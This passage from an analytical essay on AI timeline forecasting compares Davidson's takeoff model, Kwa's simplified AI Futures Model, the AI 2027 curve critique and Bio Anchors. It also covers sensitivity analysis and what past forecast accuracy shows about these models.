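Davidson built his 2023 model around the gradual automation of tasks. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and depends on how many tasks AI can do. In the model, AI takes over more tasks as training runs grow, and the people who did them move at once to the remaining ones. Because the tasks are complements, those that still need people limit total output.

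The model needs a compute requirement for every level of automation. Davidson's best guess for automating all cognitive tasks is 10³⁶ FLOP using 2022 algorithms. His summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that he interpolates between this and the requirement for 20% of tasks, which he sets four orders of magnitude lower. Below 20%, the model's code extends the same curve downwards. In the model, investors "wake up" and spending accelerates once AI can do 6% of tasks.

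A critic who examined the code found that assuming full automation is harder can, strangely, make the first few per cent of tasks easier to automate. If a forecaster decides that full automation is a thousand times harder than Davidson thought but leaves the requirement for 20% of tasks unchanged, the curve becomes steeper everywhere, including below 20%.

| Share of tasks | Requirement with Davidson's best guesses | Requirement if full automation is 1,000 times harder |
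|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10³⁰·⁶ FLOP | 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP |
| 10% | 10³¹·¹ FLOP | 10³⁰·⁵ FLOP |
| 20% | 10³² FLOP | 10³² FLOP |
| 50% | 10³³·⁷ FLOP | 10³⁵ FLOP |
| 100% | 10³⁶ FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |

Investors then wake up about two and a half years earlier, although the forecaster has learned nothing about easy tasks. The critic's alternative curve ties the requirements below 20% to the 20% level, which leaves the wake-up date unchanged and makes the time from 20% to full automation 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson's version is also defensible, since tasks that are spread out at the difficult end may also be spread out at the easy end. But few users of the model would guess that it contains this assumption.

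The critic also disputed one of Davidson's general conclusions, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff makes full automation arrive earlier. This is true in the model because a wider gap between 20% and 100% automation makes partial automation come sooner, which brings in more money and more AI help with research. In the real world, whatever widens the gap might also make AI a worse substitute for human researchers. When the critic widened the gap to ten million, lowered the elasticity of substitution in research from 0.67 to 0.44 and removed the option of trading training compute for running compute, full automation arrived later.

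The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues has the same difficulty. A modeller can change one parameter at a time, but the facts behind the parameters may be connected. Sensitivity analysis that treats the parameters as independent can therefore test combinations that would never occur and miss some that would.

### How strong the feedback has been so far

Forecasters who use plain trends can argue that none of this has mattered much yet, because the ECI kept rising at a steady rate while labs widely adopted coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

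AI use in research is growing fast. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in the months to August. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview showed better judgement than people in 64% of research decisions, up from 50% for Claude models of 2025. All these figures come from Anthropic itself, and they measure how much AI takes part in research, not how much faster algorithms improve.

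A steady index also doesn't rule out moderate feedback. Suppose AI makes research 1.4 times as productive and algorithmic progress speeds up by the same factor, from 3x to 4.7x a year. With training compute growing 4.2x a year, effective compute would grow about 17% faster, measured in powers of ten per year, and the ECI would rise by 16 points a year instead of 14. A forecaster would struggle to detect the difference in a year or two of data. Burtsev notes more generally that fast progress doesn't prove that a loop amplifies itself, and that a loop that has just begun to amplify itself may look like ordinary progress for some time.

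Feedback can also speed up algorithmic progress below the threshold. If outside inputs keep growing and the loop's strength L (the left side of the first condition) stays constant, algorithmic growth eventually settles at no less than 1 / (1 − L) times its rate without feedback. The 9% estimate gives an L of 0.56, which would raise growth from 3x a year to at least 12x. A twofold productivity gain over the same 16 points gives an L of 0.28, which would raise it to at least 4.6x. Growth might take years to reach these levels, and bottlenecks could weaken the loop first. Still, a forecaster who extends the old trend must assume that L is close to zero, which is a much stronger assumption than L being below 1.

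The case for eventual acceleration relies mostly on what would happen after full automation. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research in three areas of AI. They calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and the return stayed that high with no other bottleneck. They acknowledge that the data are limited and that direct evidence on hard-to-automate tasks and slow training runs is lacking.

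Labs could measure the most uncertain link themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. If one group used the latest model and another used its predecessor on the same kinds of projects, dividing the difference in their results by the difference in the models' ECI would estimate b directly. Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether b is rising towards the threshold or bottlenecks have begun to push it down.

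## Testing a model by simplifying it and by adding detail

Until labs run trials like these, forecasters have to work with uncertain inputs. But they can learn which assumptions a forecast depends on by changing the model and recalculating, which takes no new data. These tests can show that a forecast is fragile, but not that it is right.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest sensitivity analysis changes one input, leaves the others at their usual values and records how much the result changes. In the date formula T = D / g, suppose the gap D could be 4 or 8 powers of ten and the yearly growth g could be 1 or 0.5.

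| | g = 1 | g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| D = 4 | 4 years | 8 years |
| D = 8 | 8 years | 16 years |

From the top left, doubling the gap adds four years and halving the growth rate also adds four. Adding these effects together would give a worst case of twelve years, but the formula gives sixteen. The other four years come from an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Tests that change only one input at a time miss interactions.

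Changing one assumption at a time can miss an effect that depends on two assumptions together. Suppose automated research brings a forecast date forward by ten years, but only if AI labour can replace experimental compute and the returns to research are also high. A forecaster who starts with pessimistic values for both and changes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

Puy and Saltelli (2022) use geometry in *Mind the hubris* to show why changing one input at a time misses more as a model gains inputs. The possible values of two inputs form a square, those of three form a cube, and the pattern continues in higher dimensions. If the usual values are at the centre, changing one input at a time only tests points within the largest ball that fits inside. The corners outside the ball, where interactions tend to have their effects, take up 21% of the space with two inputs, 47%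 with three and 99.7% with ten. The number of possible interactions among k inputs is 2^k − k − 1, or 247 for eight inputs and 8.6 billion for 33. Most of them will be negligible in any real model, but one-at-a-time tests can't identify the exceptions.

### Sobol indices

Variance-based analysis changes all the inputs together. The forecaster draws them at random from their ranges, runs the model many times and works out how much of the variance in the results each input explains. The first-order Sobol index of an input x, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

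S = variance of the average result at each value of x / total variance

If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the average wait is 9 years and the variance is 19. The average is 6 years when D is 4 and 12 years when D is 8, and the variance of those two averages is 9. The first-order index of D is therefore 9/19, or 47%. The index of g is the same, and the remaining 5% of the variance comes from their interaction. The total-order index adds an input's interactions to its own effect, so it is 53% for each input.

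In the example of automated research, suppose each condition has a 50% chance of holding, independently of the other. Each condition then has a first-order index of one third, and their interaction accounts for the remaining third of the variance. The analysis therefore shows that both conditions are important, which the one-at-a-time test missed.

If an input's total-order index is near zero, a forecaster can fix the input at any value in its range without changing the spread of results much. A low first-order index isn't enough, because the input may still affect the results through interactions with other inputs.

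The usual method assumes that the inputs vary independently. The indices also depend on the ranges the forecaster chooses and on the scale of the result. The interaction in the table disappears if the forecaster analyses the logarithm of the waiting time T, because log T = log D − log g. Logarithms also help when a few runs give dates centuries away, since those runs would otherwise account for most of the variance.

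### Changing the equations

A forecaster can test a model's equations by replacing a total with its parts, merging parts into a total, or swapping one formula for another. Varying the inputs leaves the equations unchanged, so it doesn't test them.

Splitting a total into parts matters most when the parts grow at different rates. Suppose 90 units of some input double each year while another 10 units grow sixfold. The total grows 2.4x in the first year. Extending that rate for five years gives 80-fold growth, while projecting the parts separately gives 806-fold, even though the two forecasts agree after one year. If both parts grew 2.4x a year, the split would make no difference.

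To compare formulas, the modeller can add an input whose random value determines which formula the model uses. Puy, Beneventano and colleagues did this in *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (2022), using a model of how much water farmers need for irrigation. Scientists have about 50 equations for one step, the evaporation from a reference crop, and the results of two of the most common can differ by a factor of two or more. Switching between those two at random made the model's results much more uncertain than using either one alone.

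The same method works for AI forecasts. Suppose one growth curve gives a date around 2030 and another gives one around 2038, each with a standard deviation of two years. If the curves are equally plausible, the combined standard deviation is 4.5 years, and the choice of curve accounts for 80% of the variance, so a forecaster who picked one curve and varied only its parameters would miss most of the uncertainty.

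*Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (2025) applies this approach to statistical studies of four topics, including democratisation and trust in institutions. It varies the period, the sample, the outcome measure and the other variables in the equation. The estimates were highly sensitive to these choices, mostly to those about sampling and measurement. AI forecasters make the same kind of choice when they decide which tasks and years of data to use.

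### From 33 parameters to 8

The AI Futures Model first estimates when AI will fully automate coding. It then adds research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, and follows AI's progress to the level of the best human researcher and beyond. Thomas Kwa cut the model's 33 parameters to eight in about 15 hours, and described the result in METR's February 2026 note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

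Kwa's model has two equations. The first gives the speed at which algorithmic efficiency S improves:

speed of improvement = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ measure how much additional labour and compute help, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The second equation makes automation follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows:

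f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(C × S) − ln(E))))

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises.

The term 1 / (1 − f) is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up part of a job helps only so much, because the rest still takes as long as before. In Kwa's model, AI does its tasks so quickly that they never delay the research, and people concentrate on the remaining tasks. With half of the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and with 99% automated it gets 100 times as much. Research speeds up by less than that because α is well below 1.

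| Assumption | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of capability | METR's time horizon | Effective compute |
| Growth of capability before full automation of coding | Can be faster than exponential in effective compute | No such acceleration |
| Automation | AI eventually does all coding | AI approaches 100% of research but never reaches it |
| Tasks left to people | AI work can make up for them slightly | AI work can't make up for them |
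| Labour and compute | Slight complements | Cobb–Douglas |
| Research taste | A separate skill with about six parameters | Left out |

Kwa chose most of these simplifications to make the forecast more cautious. The Cobb–Douglas rule has the opposite effect, because it lets growing compute make up for scarce labour more easily.

He drew the inputs from ranges he describes as educated guesses. In January 2026, algorithmic efficiency grows 5x a year and AI has automated 25% to 50% of research tasks. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032, although he writes "late 2032" in one place in the note and "mid-2032" in another.

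With every input in the middle of its range, raising automation from its starting level to 99% takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the initial rate of 13x a year, this would take 5.7 years. The slowdown in compute growth adds more than a year, which puts the date around the end of 2032. By then, compute has raised the pace of research almost 50-fold, additional staff 1.7-fold and additional automation 2.4-fold. If AI's contribution stayed at its January 2026 level, the date would be less than a year later. The feedback that the larger model describes in detail therefore has little effect on this date, at least under Kwa's assumptions about labour and compute.

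Kwa tested each parameter by fixing it at various values and drawing the others from their ranges. β and 1/v (the slowness of automation) moved the date most. The median reached 2036 only when 1/v exceeded 3.6, the value at which going from 50% to 73% automation takes 37 times as much effective compute. A β of 0.9 gave a median of 2034. The division of research between labour and compute mattered little, which Kwa attributes to both growing quickly.

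His test doesn't show what happens when β and 1/v are both high. With the other inputs in the middle of their ranges, the highest 1/v alone gives a date around 2038, the highest β alone gives 2035, and both together give about 2041. That is only slightly later than the date you get by adding the two separate delays, so the interaction between these parameters has little effect here.

Changing the automation curve moves the forecast date more. On Kwa's curve, going from 90% to 99% automation takes about 930 times as much effective compute. If the last tasks are harder and this step takes a million times as much, the date moves from about the end of 2032 to 2038. A reader who extended the model similarly found that adding bottlenecks delayed the date by perhaps two years, while the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute seemed to matter a lot.

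### The parameter worth 21 years

Kwa simplified the model partly because of one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor. It sets how much effective compute (counted in powers of ten) each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the one before. If the factor is 1, every doubling takes the same amount, and if it is 0.9, each takes 10% less than the last, so growth speeds up. Kwa says that changing this parameter alone can move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

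One of the model's authors replied that a value of 1 gives 2035 with his own settings for the other parameters. He added that the model also allows values above 1, which can delay the date by any amount. His reply narrows the range for one set of assumptions but confirms that the parameter has a large effect on the forecast. Like the curvature in the seven-reading example, it has this effect while barely changing the fit to past data.

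Kwa instead proposes measuring uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' work, and forecasting automation from that. Suppose uplift was 1.6x at the start of 2026, which under Amdahl's law means AI had automated 37.5% of the work. He argues that if automation was at most 20% a year earlier, it must be rising steeply, which makes very late dates less likely.

The result is sensitive to the earlier figure. If automation rose from 20% to 37.5% in a year and continued along the same S-shaped curve at the same pace, it would reach 99% in late 2031. If it rose from 30% instead, it would reach 99% only in 2041. These starting points correspond to uplifts of 1.25x and 1.43x in early 2025, and nobody measured uplift precisely enough to tell them apart. For this sort of reason, one of the larger model's authors doubted that uplift gives much narrower ranges yet, though he and Kwa agreed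 that it could become the better measure by the end of 2026.

The same author thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that he was less certain overall than the model's results implied. Leaving out the growth factor removes a source of spread from the results but adds no evidence about how growth will change.

### When the curve outweighs the data

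The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier one, published in April 2025 with the scenario AI 2027. That June, a computational physicist who had gone through the code published a long critique of it. The earlier model gave about 40% to 45% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling took 4.5 months, so the time needed for n doublings was

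4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

As n grows, the total time for n doublings approaches 45 months but never exceeds it. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months whatever its starting value. Starting at 15 nanoseconds would give the same date as starting at the actual 15 minutes. The critic argued that the forecast depended on the choice of curve and hardly at all on the data.

The forecasters replied that lowering the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because they think doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, regardless of the date. The table compares these rules for a target of one working month (167 hours), without the additional speed-up from AI's help with research.

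| Rule for the doubling time | From 15 minutes | From 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4.5 months | 42 months | 56 months |
| Starts at 4.5 months and shrinks 10% per doubling | 28 months | 33 months |
| Shrinks 10% per doubling, and is 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes | 28 months | 45 months |

The reply answers the objection about starting data. When the doubling time depends on the horizon, an AI that starts three doublings behind arrives 17 months later, rather than less than five. But the rule still gives 28 months for the real starting point, so the reply doesn't settle whether growth is speeding up in this way.

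The critic fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fitted about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months. The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but defended theirs on conceptual grounds. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have no limit on its horizon, so if a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the growth of horizons must eventually accelerate.

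This argument makes some acceleration plausible in the long run, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts. A curve that stays exponential up to a horizon of one month and accelerates afterwards reaches that horizon on the same date as a curve that never accelerates. The forecasters acknowledged that they hadn't developed their reasoning well when they published, but they still concluded that they should have given accelerating curves more weight.

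Other parts of the critique led to corrections. One method in the original forecast appeared to use a curve fitted to scores on a benchmark of research tasks, but the code relied on dates the forecasters had chosen. They clarified this and dropped the benchmark from the new model. They also fixed an error in how they modeled the growth of AI's help with research, which alone moved the median by nine months. All the corrections, including those from a second critic, moved the median in the simpler of the two methods from August 2027 to November 2029, using Eli Lifland's settings. The probability of superhuman coding AI by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

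The new model treats the growth factor as uncertain, with a median of 0.92. The critic thought the model had too many parameters for so few data points. The forecasters answered that they would otherwise have to adjust for the same factors by intuition, and that putting them in the model lets other people inspect the guesses. The critique supports this point, since the critic could identify the curve's odd behaviour only because the forecasters had published it. The critique also supports the case for simplicity, since nobody noticed the problem until an outsider spent a long time on the code.

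### What agreement between models proves

Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. He also suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Philosophers of science have long debated how much agreement between models proves.

The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that scientists could learn from unrealistic models by building several that simplify in different ways. If they all give the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies," he wrote. The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea beyond models to measurements and experiments, and warned that seemingly independent methods may share a hidden source of error.

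Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models proves little unless scientists know that at least one of them is accurate. If all the models are false, they may agree because of an assumption they share. Michael Weisberg later proposed a more modest use for robustness analysis. In his account, scientists look for the structure the agreeing models share and conclude that wherever this structure exists, and nothing interferes, the result will follow. They need separate evidence that the structure exists in the real world.

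Kwa's model and its parent have a lot in common:

- Both multiply compute by a single figure for algorithmic efficiency.
- Both make automation an S-shaped function of the logarithm of effective compute.
- Both assume that improvements get harder to find at a steady rate.
- Both leave out training data as a separate input, as well as AI's effects on the wider economy.
- Kwa's compute forecast after 2030 approximates the one in the larger model, and he took many of his parameter ranges from other forecasters.

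The two models' agreement is good evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on the assumptions where they differ. AI could automate nearly all AI research by the early 2030s even if time horizons never accelerate and research taste plays no separate role. But the agreement provides no evidence about the assumptions the models share, such as the S-shaped curve. If the last tenth of research tasks is much harder than that curve implies, both models will probably give dates that are too early.

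Suppose two models share assumptions that produce an error with a standard deviation of four years, and each model's own assumptions add an independent error of two years. A single model then has a typical error of 4.5 years, and averaging the two reduces it only to 4.2. The models would usually agree to within about three years, so a forecaster who judged their accuracy from the gap between them would be far too confident.

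A more independent check would avoid effective compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* mentions one based on the revenue of leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1x annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, comparable to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. This calculation gives a similar date without using any of the equations above. But it also assumes that a fast trend will continue for years, and the forecasters point out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. Kwa's claim relies on the same assumption, since he makes an exception for progress that hits a wall, so it is best read as a conditional claim of the kind Weisberg describes.

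### What added detail does to uncertainty

Puy and colleagues found that adding detail to a model tends to make its answer less precise when no data are available to check the results, though modellers often expect the opposite. Each new process adds inputs that somebody has to estimate, and multiplying uncertain inputs creates interactions that widen the range of results further.

They measured a model's real complexity in two ways, which they call its effective dimensions. The first is the number of inputs with a total-order Sobol index above 5%. The second is the size of the largest group of interacting inputs needed to explain 99% of the variance. If single inputs and pairs are enough, for example, this number is two.

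Puy and colleagues tested the pattern on more than two million artificial models, made by randomly combining 13 types of function. Uncertainty generally rose with the number of parameters and the size of the groups in which they interacted. Adding parameters without enlarging those groups didn't necessarily increase uncertainty.

Puy and colleagues also examined how uncertainty changed in real models as the models became more detailed. One model follows radioactive material from a waste store through a protective buffer and the surrounding rock to the people who drink the water. The number of influential inputs rose from one to two, then five, then six, and uncertainty jumped most when the material entered the rock. They conclude that regulators should limit how much radioactivity leaves the buffer, since nobody can predict the dose to people well. AI forecasters could look for a similar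 point in the chain from spending to effective compute, benchmark scores and automated work, and forecast the last step before the uncertainty jumps.

The pattern has exceptions. In a comparison of three epidemic models, adding vaccination to the simplest one hardly changed the uncertainty, while adding different vaccination strategies increased it a lot. Detail can also reduce uncertainty if forecasters can estimate the parts separately. Suppose a forecaster can only guess that effective compute grows by 0.6 powers of ten a year, give or take 0.3. If they can instead estimate three sources of that growth separately, each contributing 0.2, give or take 0.1, and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by only 0.17. If the errors all go in the same direction, the uncertainty is still 0.3.

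A model can look precise only because it leaves something out, as the straight-line forecast from seven readings did, so a wider range doesn't necessarily make a forecast worse. Puy and colleagues sum up their position as "model responsibly" instead of "simple is beautiful", and they mainly criticise detailed models whose developers never explore the uncertainty. They recommend recalculating the uncertainty each time a model grows. If a new process changes neither the median nor the spread, the modeller can remove it. If it widens the spread a lot, the simpler model probably understated the uncertainty, and the new process is worth measuring.

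Even the largest models leave out some uncertainty, which their authors add by judgement. In December 2025, the AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085 for his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

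## Testing a model against what happened

Changing a model's inputs and equations shows which assumptions matter, but judging the accuracy of its forecasts requires comparing them with what happened. The best-known models of AI progress date from 2020 or later, so their track record is short. Researchers in other fields have compared thousands of forecasts with results, and some of their findings apply to AI.

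### Simple and complex methods

*Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) reviewed 32 papers that tested simple forecasting methods against complex ones on problems such as sales, air traffic and elections. In 84% of the 97 comparisons, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the errors of complex methods were 27% larger on average.

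Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use its forecasts can understand it, however many variables it has, so these results don't necessarily favour coarse models. One of their examples is a model of American presidential elections that gives equal weight to 27 variables. Its errors were 48% smaller than those of the typical established model, which used fewer variables but fitted their weights to past elections.

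They also see splitting a total into parts as a way to simplify a problem. In a study of traffic accidents, separate forecasts for urban and other roads were more accurate in at least 76% of 63 comparisons. Splitting helps most when different causes drive the parts and the forecaster has good data on each. It may not help when data are scarce. If the forecaster multiplies the parts together, as in effective compute, the errors in the parts can multiply too.

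The review gives reason to distrust models that few people can follow and to compare any elaborate model with a plain trend, but little reason to prefer one growth rate to three.

Most of the comparisons (62 of 97) involved extrapolation, and the large forecasting competitions among them mostly looked no more than 18 months ahead. AI forecasters look much further ahead, often to an event that has never happened. Several of the successful simple methods assume little change, or shrink a trend towards zero when its future is uncertain. For example, if effective compute grows tenfold this year and its growth in powers of ten then shrinks by 10% each year, it gains 6.5 powers of ten in a decade, rather than the ten it would gain at a steady rate. Forecasters who had shrunk the trend this way in 2020 would have underestimated AI progress so far.

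Green and Armstrong describe their estimate as crude, partly because the papers define simplicity differently. Simple methods had 34% smaller errors in a large competition published in 1982, but only about 1% smaller in one published in 2000. *Is there a golden rule?* (2015), a commentary in the same journal issue, discusses a related rule that forecasters should be conservative. It accepts the main idea but objects to applying such rules automatically.

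### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the kind of trend extrapolation that AI forecasters use. They collected yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. For each technology, they estimated the trend from the six years of data up to a given past date and extended it up to 20 years beyond that date. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with the actual costs.

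In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock of typical size K. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year puts every later year behind. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the typical error is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The τ under the root comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the trend, and it is the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the past record.

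| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.6 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 4.0 K |
| 20 | 10 K | 6.7 K |

Forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The model fit well once it allowed for these runs. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the most tested in detail. Trends sometimes broke, but not so often or so sharply that forecasting became useless.

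Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement (in natural logarithms), so for fast-moving technologies the uncertainty about dates hardly depends on speed. For a technology that improves 1.4x a year, K is about 0.28. A ten-year forecast estimated from 16 yearly changes has a typical error of 3.3 years, or about 4.6 years if the squared error is twice as large. With only five yearly changes, it is about six years.

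AI forecasts probably deserve wider ranges than this. The fastest-improving technology in the data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell 2.3-fold a year, while estimates of growth in effective compute are around tenfold a year. Costs have a natural unit, unlike capability. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies that hadn't clearly improved over the whole record, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out.

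Adding a cause to the trend didn't improve forecasts much. Under Wright's law, costs fall as cumulative production grows, rather than with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this rule with forecasts from time trends and found that the two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Time and compute are similarly hard to separate in AI.

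### How Bio Anchors worked

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report is the best test case among AI forecasts, because six years of data now exist for its inputs. She weighted several ways of estimating how much training compute human-level AI would need. For each, she also assumed how fast better algorithms would reduce that requirement and how far they could reduce it.

| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | Largest possible saving, about |
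|---|---|---|---|
| A human lifetime of learning | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 100x |
| Neural network, short tasks | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years | 100x |
| The human genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 1,000x |
| Neural network, long tasks | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years | 10,000x |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years | 100,000x |

Cotra then projected how much compute developers could afford, based on the price of computation and their willingness to spend, and calculated the probability that this amount would meet the requirement by each year. The middle estimates of the requirement were roughly twelve powers of ten above GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP. Her median date was around 2050.

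### The inputs against later data

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares the expected growth rates with later figures from Epoch AI. He gives the total rates and the rates for algorithms. The expected growth of compute in the table is the total rate divided by the rate for algorithms.

| Yearly growth | Expected | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
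| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Effective compute | 3.6x | 10.7x |

Algorithms account for 77% of the shortfall, measured in powers of ten. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation, but both left out the length of training runs. That length grew 1.53x a year, which is more than the whole error in compute.

Crossing twelve powers of ten takes almost 22 years at 3.6x a year and less than 12 years at 10.7x. From 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. (Cotra's own date was later because her model had growth slow down as spending reached economic limits.)

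John Crox reports a wider gap in a 2025 update of Davidson's model, with effective compute growing about 12x a year instead of the expected 2.5x. Crox based the actual rate on Epoch's direct estimate that training compute grew 4x to 5x a year, whereas Alexander multiplied the separate causes of growth to get 3.6x. The expected rate comes from the settings of the interactive version of Davidson's model, in which higher spending increases compute about 1.9x a year, algorithms improve about 1.2x a year, and better hardware adds a small amount.

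Crox made two changes to Davidson's model that together moved human-level AI to 2030. Epoch's growth rates account for only about half of that shift, but Alexander attributes all of it to Epoch's figures.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

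Crox lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research and development. He acknowledged that this estimate is hard to ground in data. He also considered more cautious and more aggressive scenarios, and summarised the result as around 2030. This date agrees with current expectations partly because of a judgement made in 2025, so the agreement doesn't show that the original model would have been right with better growth rates.

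Nobody has yet built the kind of AI that Cotra was forecasting, so her date for its arrival, unlike her growth rates, can't yet be checked against data. It can only be compared with what people expect now, which Alexander puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. If progress stalls, a date in the 2050s could still turn out to be right.

### A wrong number or an omitted detail

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one study of image recognition. The study retrained six leading systems released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

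Cotra used an even lower rate, 1.3x a year instead of 1.7x, because large groups of researchers had worked directly on the image task, while nobody could yet practise on human-level AI. She also thought that human-level AI might require progress on several separate problems. Her reduction accounts for about 30% of the error, measured in powers of ten. The other 70% is the difference between the image study's rate and the 3x a year that Epoch AI later estimated for language models.

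The immediate cause was a wrong number, since a user could enter 3x without changing the equations. But the number was wrong because a single rate leaves out differences between tasks. Alexander cites later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones. Some savings also depend on the size of the training run, which a single rate leaves out too.

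Correcting the rate would also have exposed a problem in the model's structure. Under the estimate for a neural network that learns medium-length tasks, algorithms could improve at most a thousandfold from their 2020 level. A user who changed the rate to 3x a year but kept that limit would have forecast that algorithmic progress would end after 6.3 years, in 2026.

Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that many readers would want to change her assumptions. AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later recalled adjusting the parameters in her spreadsheet to match his own views and getting a median of around 2030. The same equations could therefore produce dates twenty years apart, depending on the user's judgements.

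### What the critics got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then.

Alexander thinks the shift Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened. He considers the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 too small a change to count as a new approach. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* argues that it was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant, because it altered how capability grows with training compute. One commenter replied that reasoning models gave about two years of progress almost for free but couldn't keep doing so, because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

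Epoch AI estimates that the new methods replaced about a tenfold increase in pretraining. That is one of the twelve powers of ten in the gap, which supports Alexander on this point. Yudkowsky's expectation of an earlier date still looks better than Cotra's, but for a different reason from the one he emphasised.

The critique of Alexander also defends Yudkowsky's doubts about averaging. Multiplying five guesses can give a useful rough estimate if each is wrong by about a factor of two, because independent errors partly cancel and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. This fails if one of the guesses has no connection to the answer. According to the critique, the evolution estimate is such a guess, because over 90% of the computation it counts took place in nematode worms. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so removing them barely changes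 the date. That is true of the median, but including them also widens the range of dates, which a reader may mistake for a careful measure of uncertainty.

Some supporters never treated the date as precise. Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* uses the method to set limits on plausible dates. The forecast holds up better when read this way, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to plan for 2030 or 2050.

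The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper, but that assumption turned out not to be the decisive input. He also remarked briefly that the figure for algorithmic progress was based on very little research, and that figure had the largest error.

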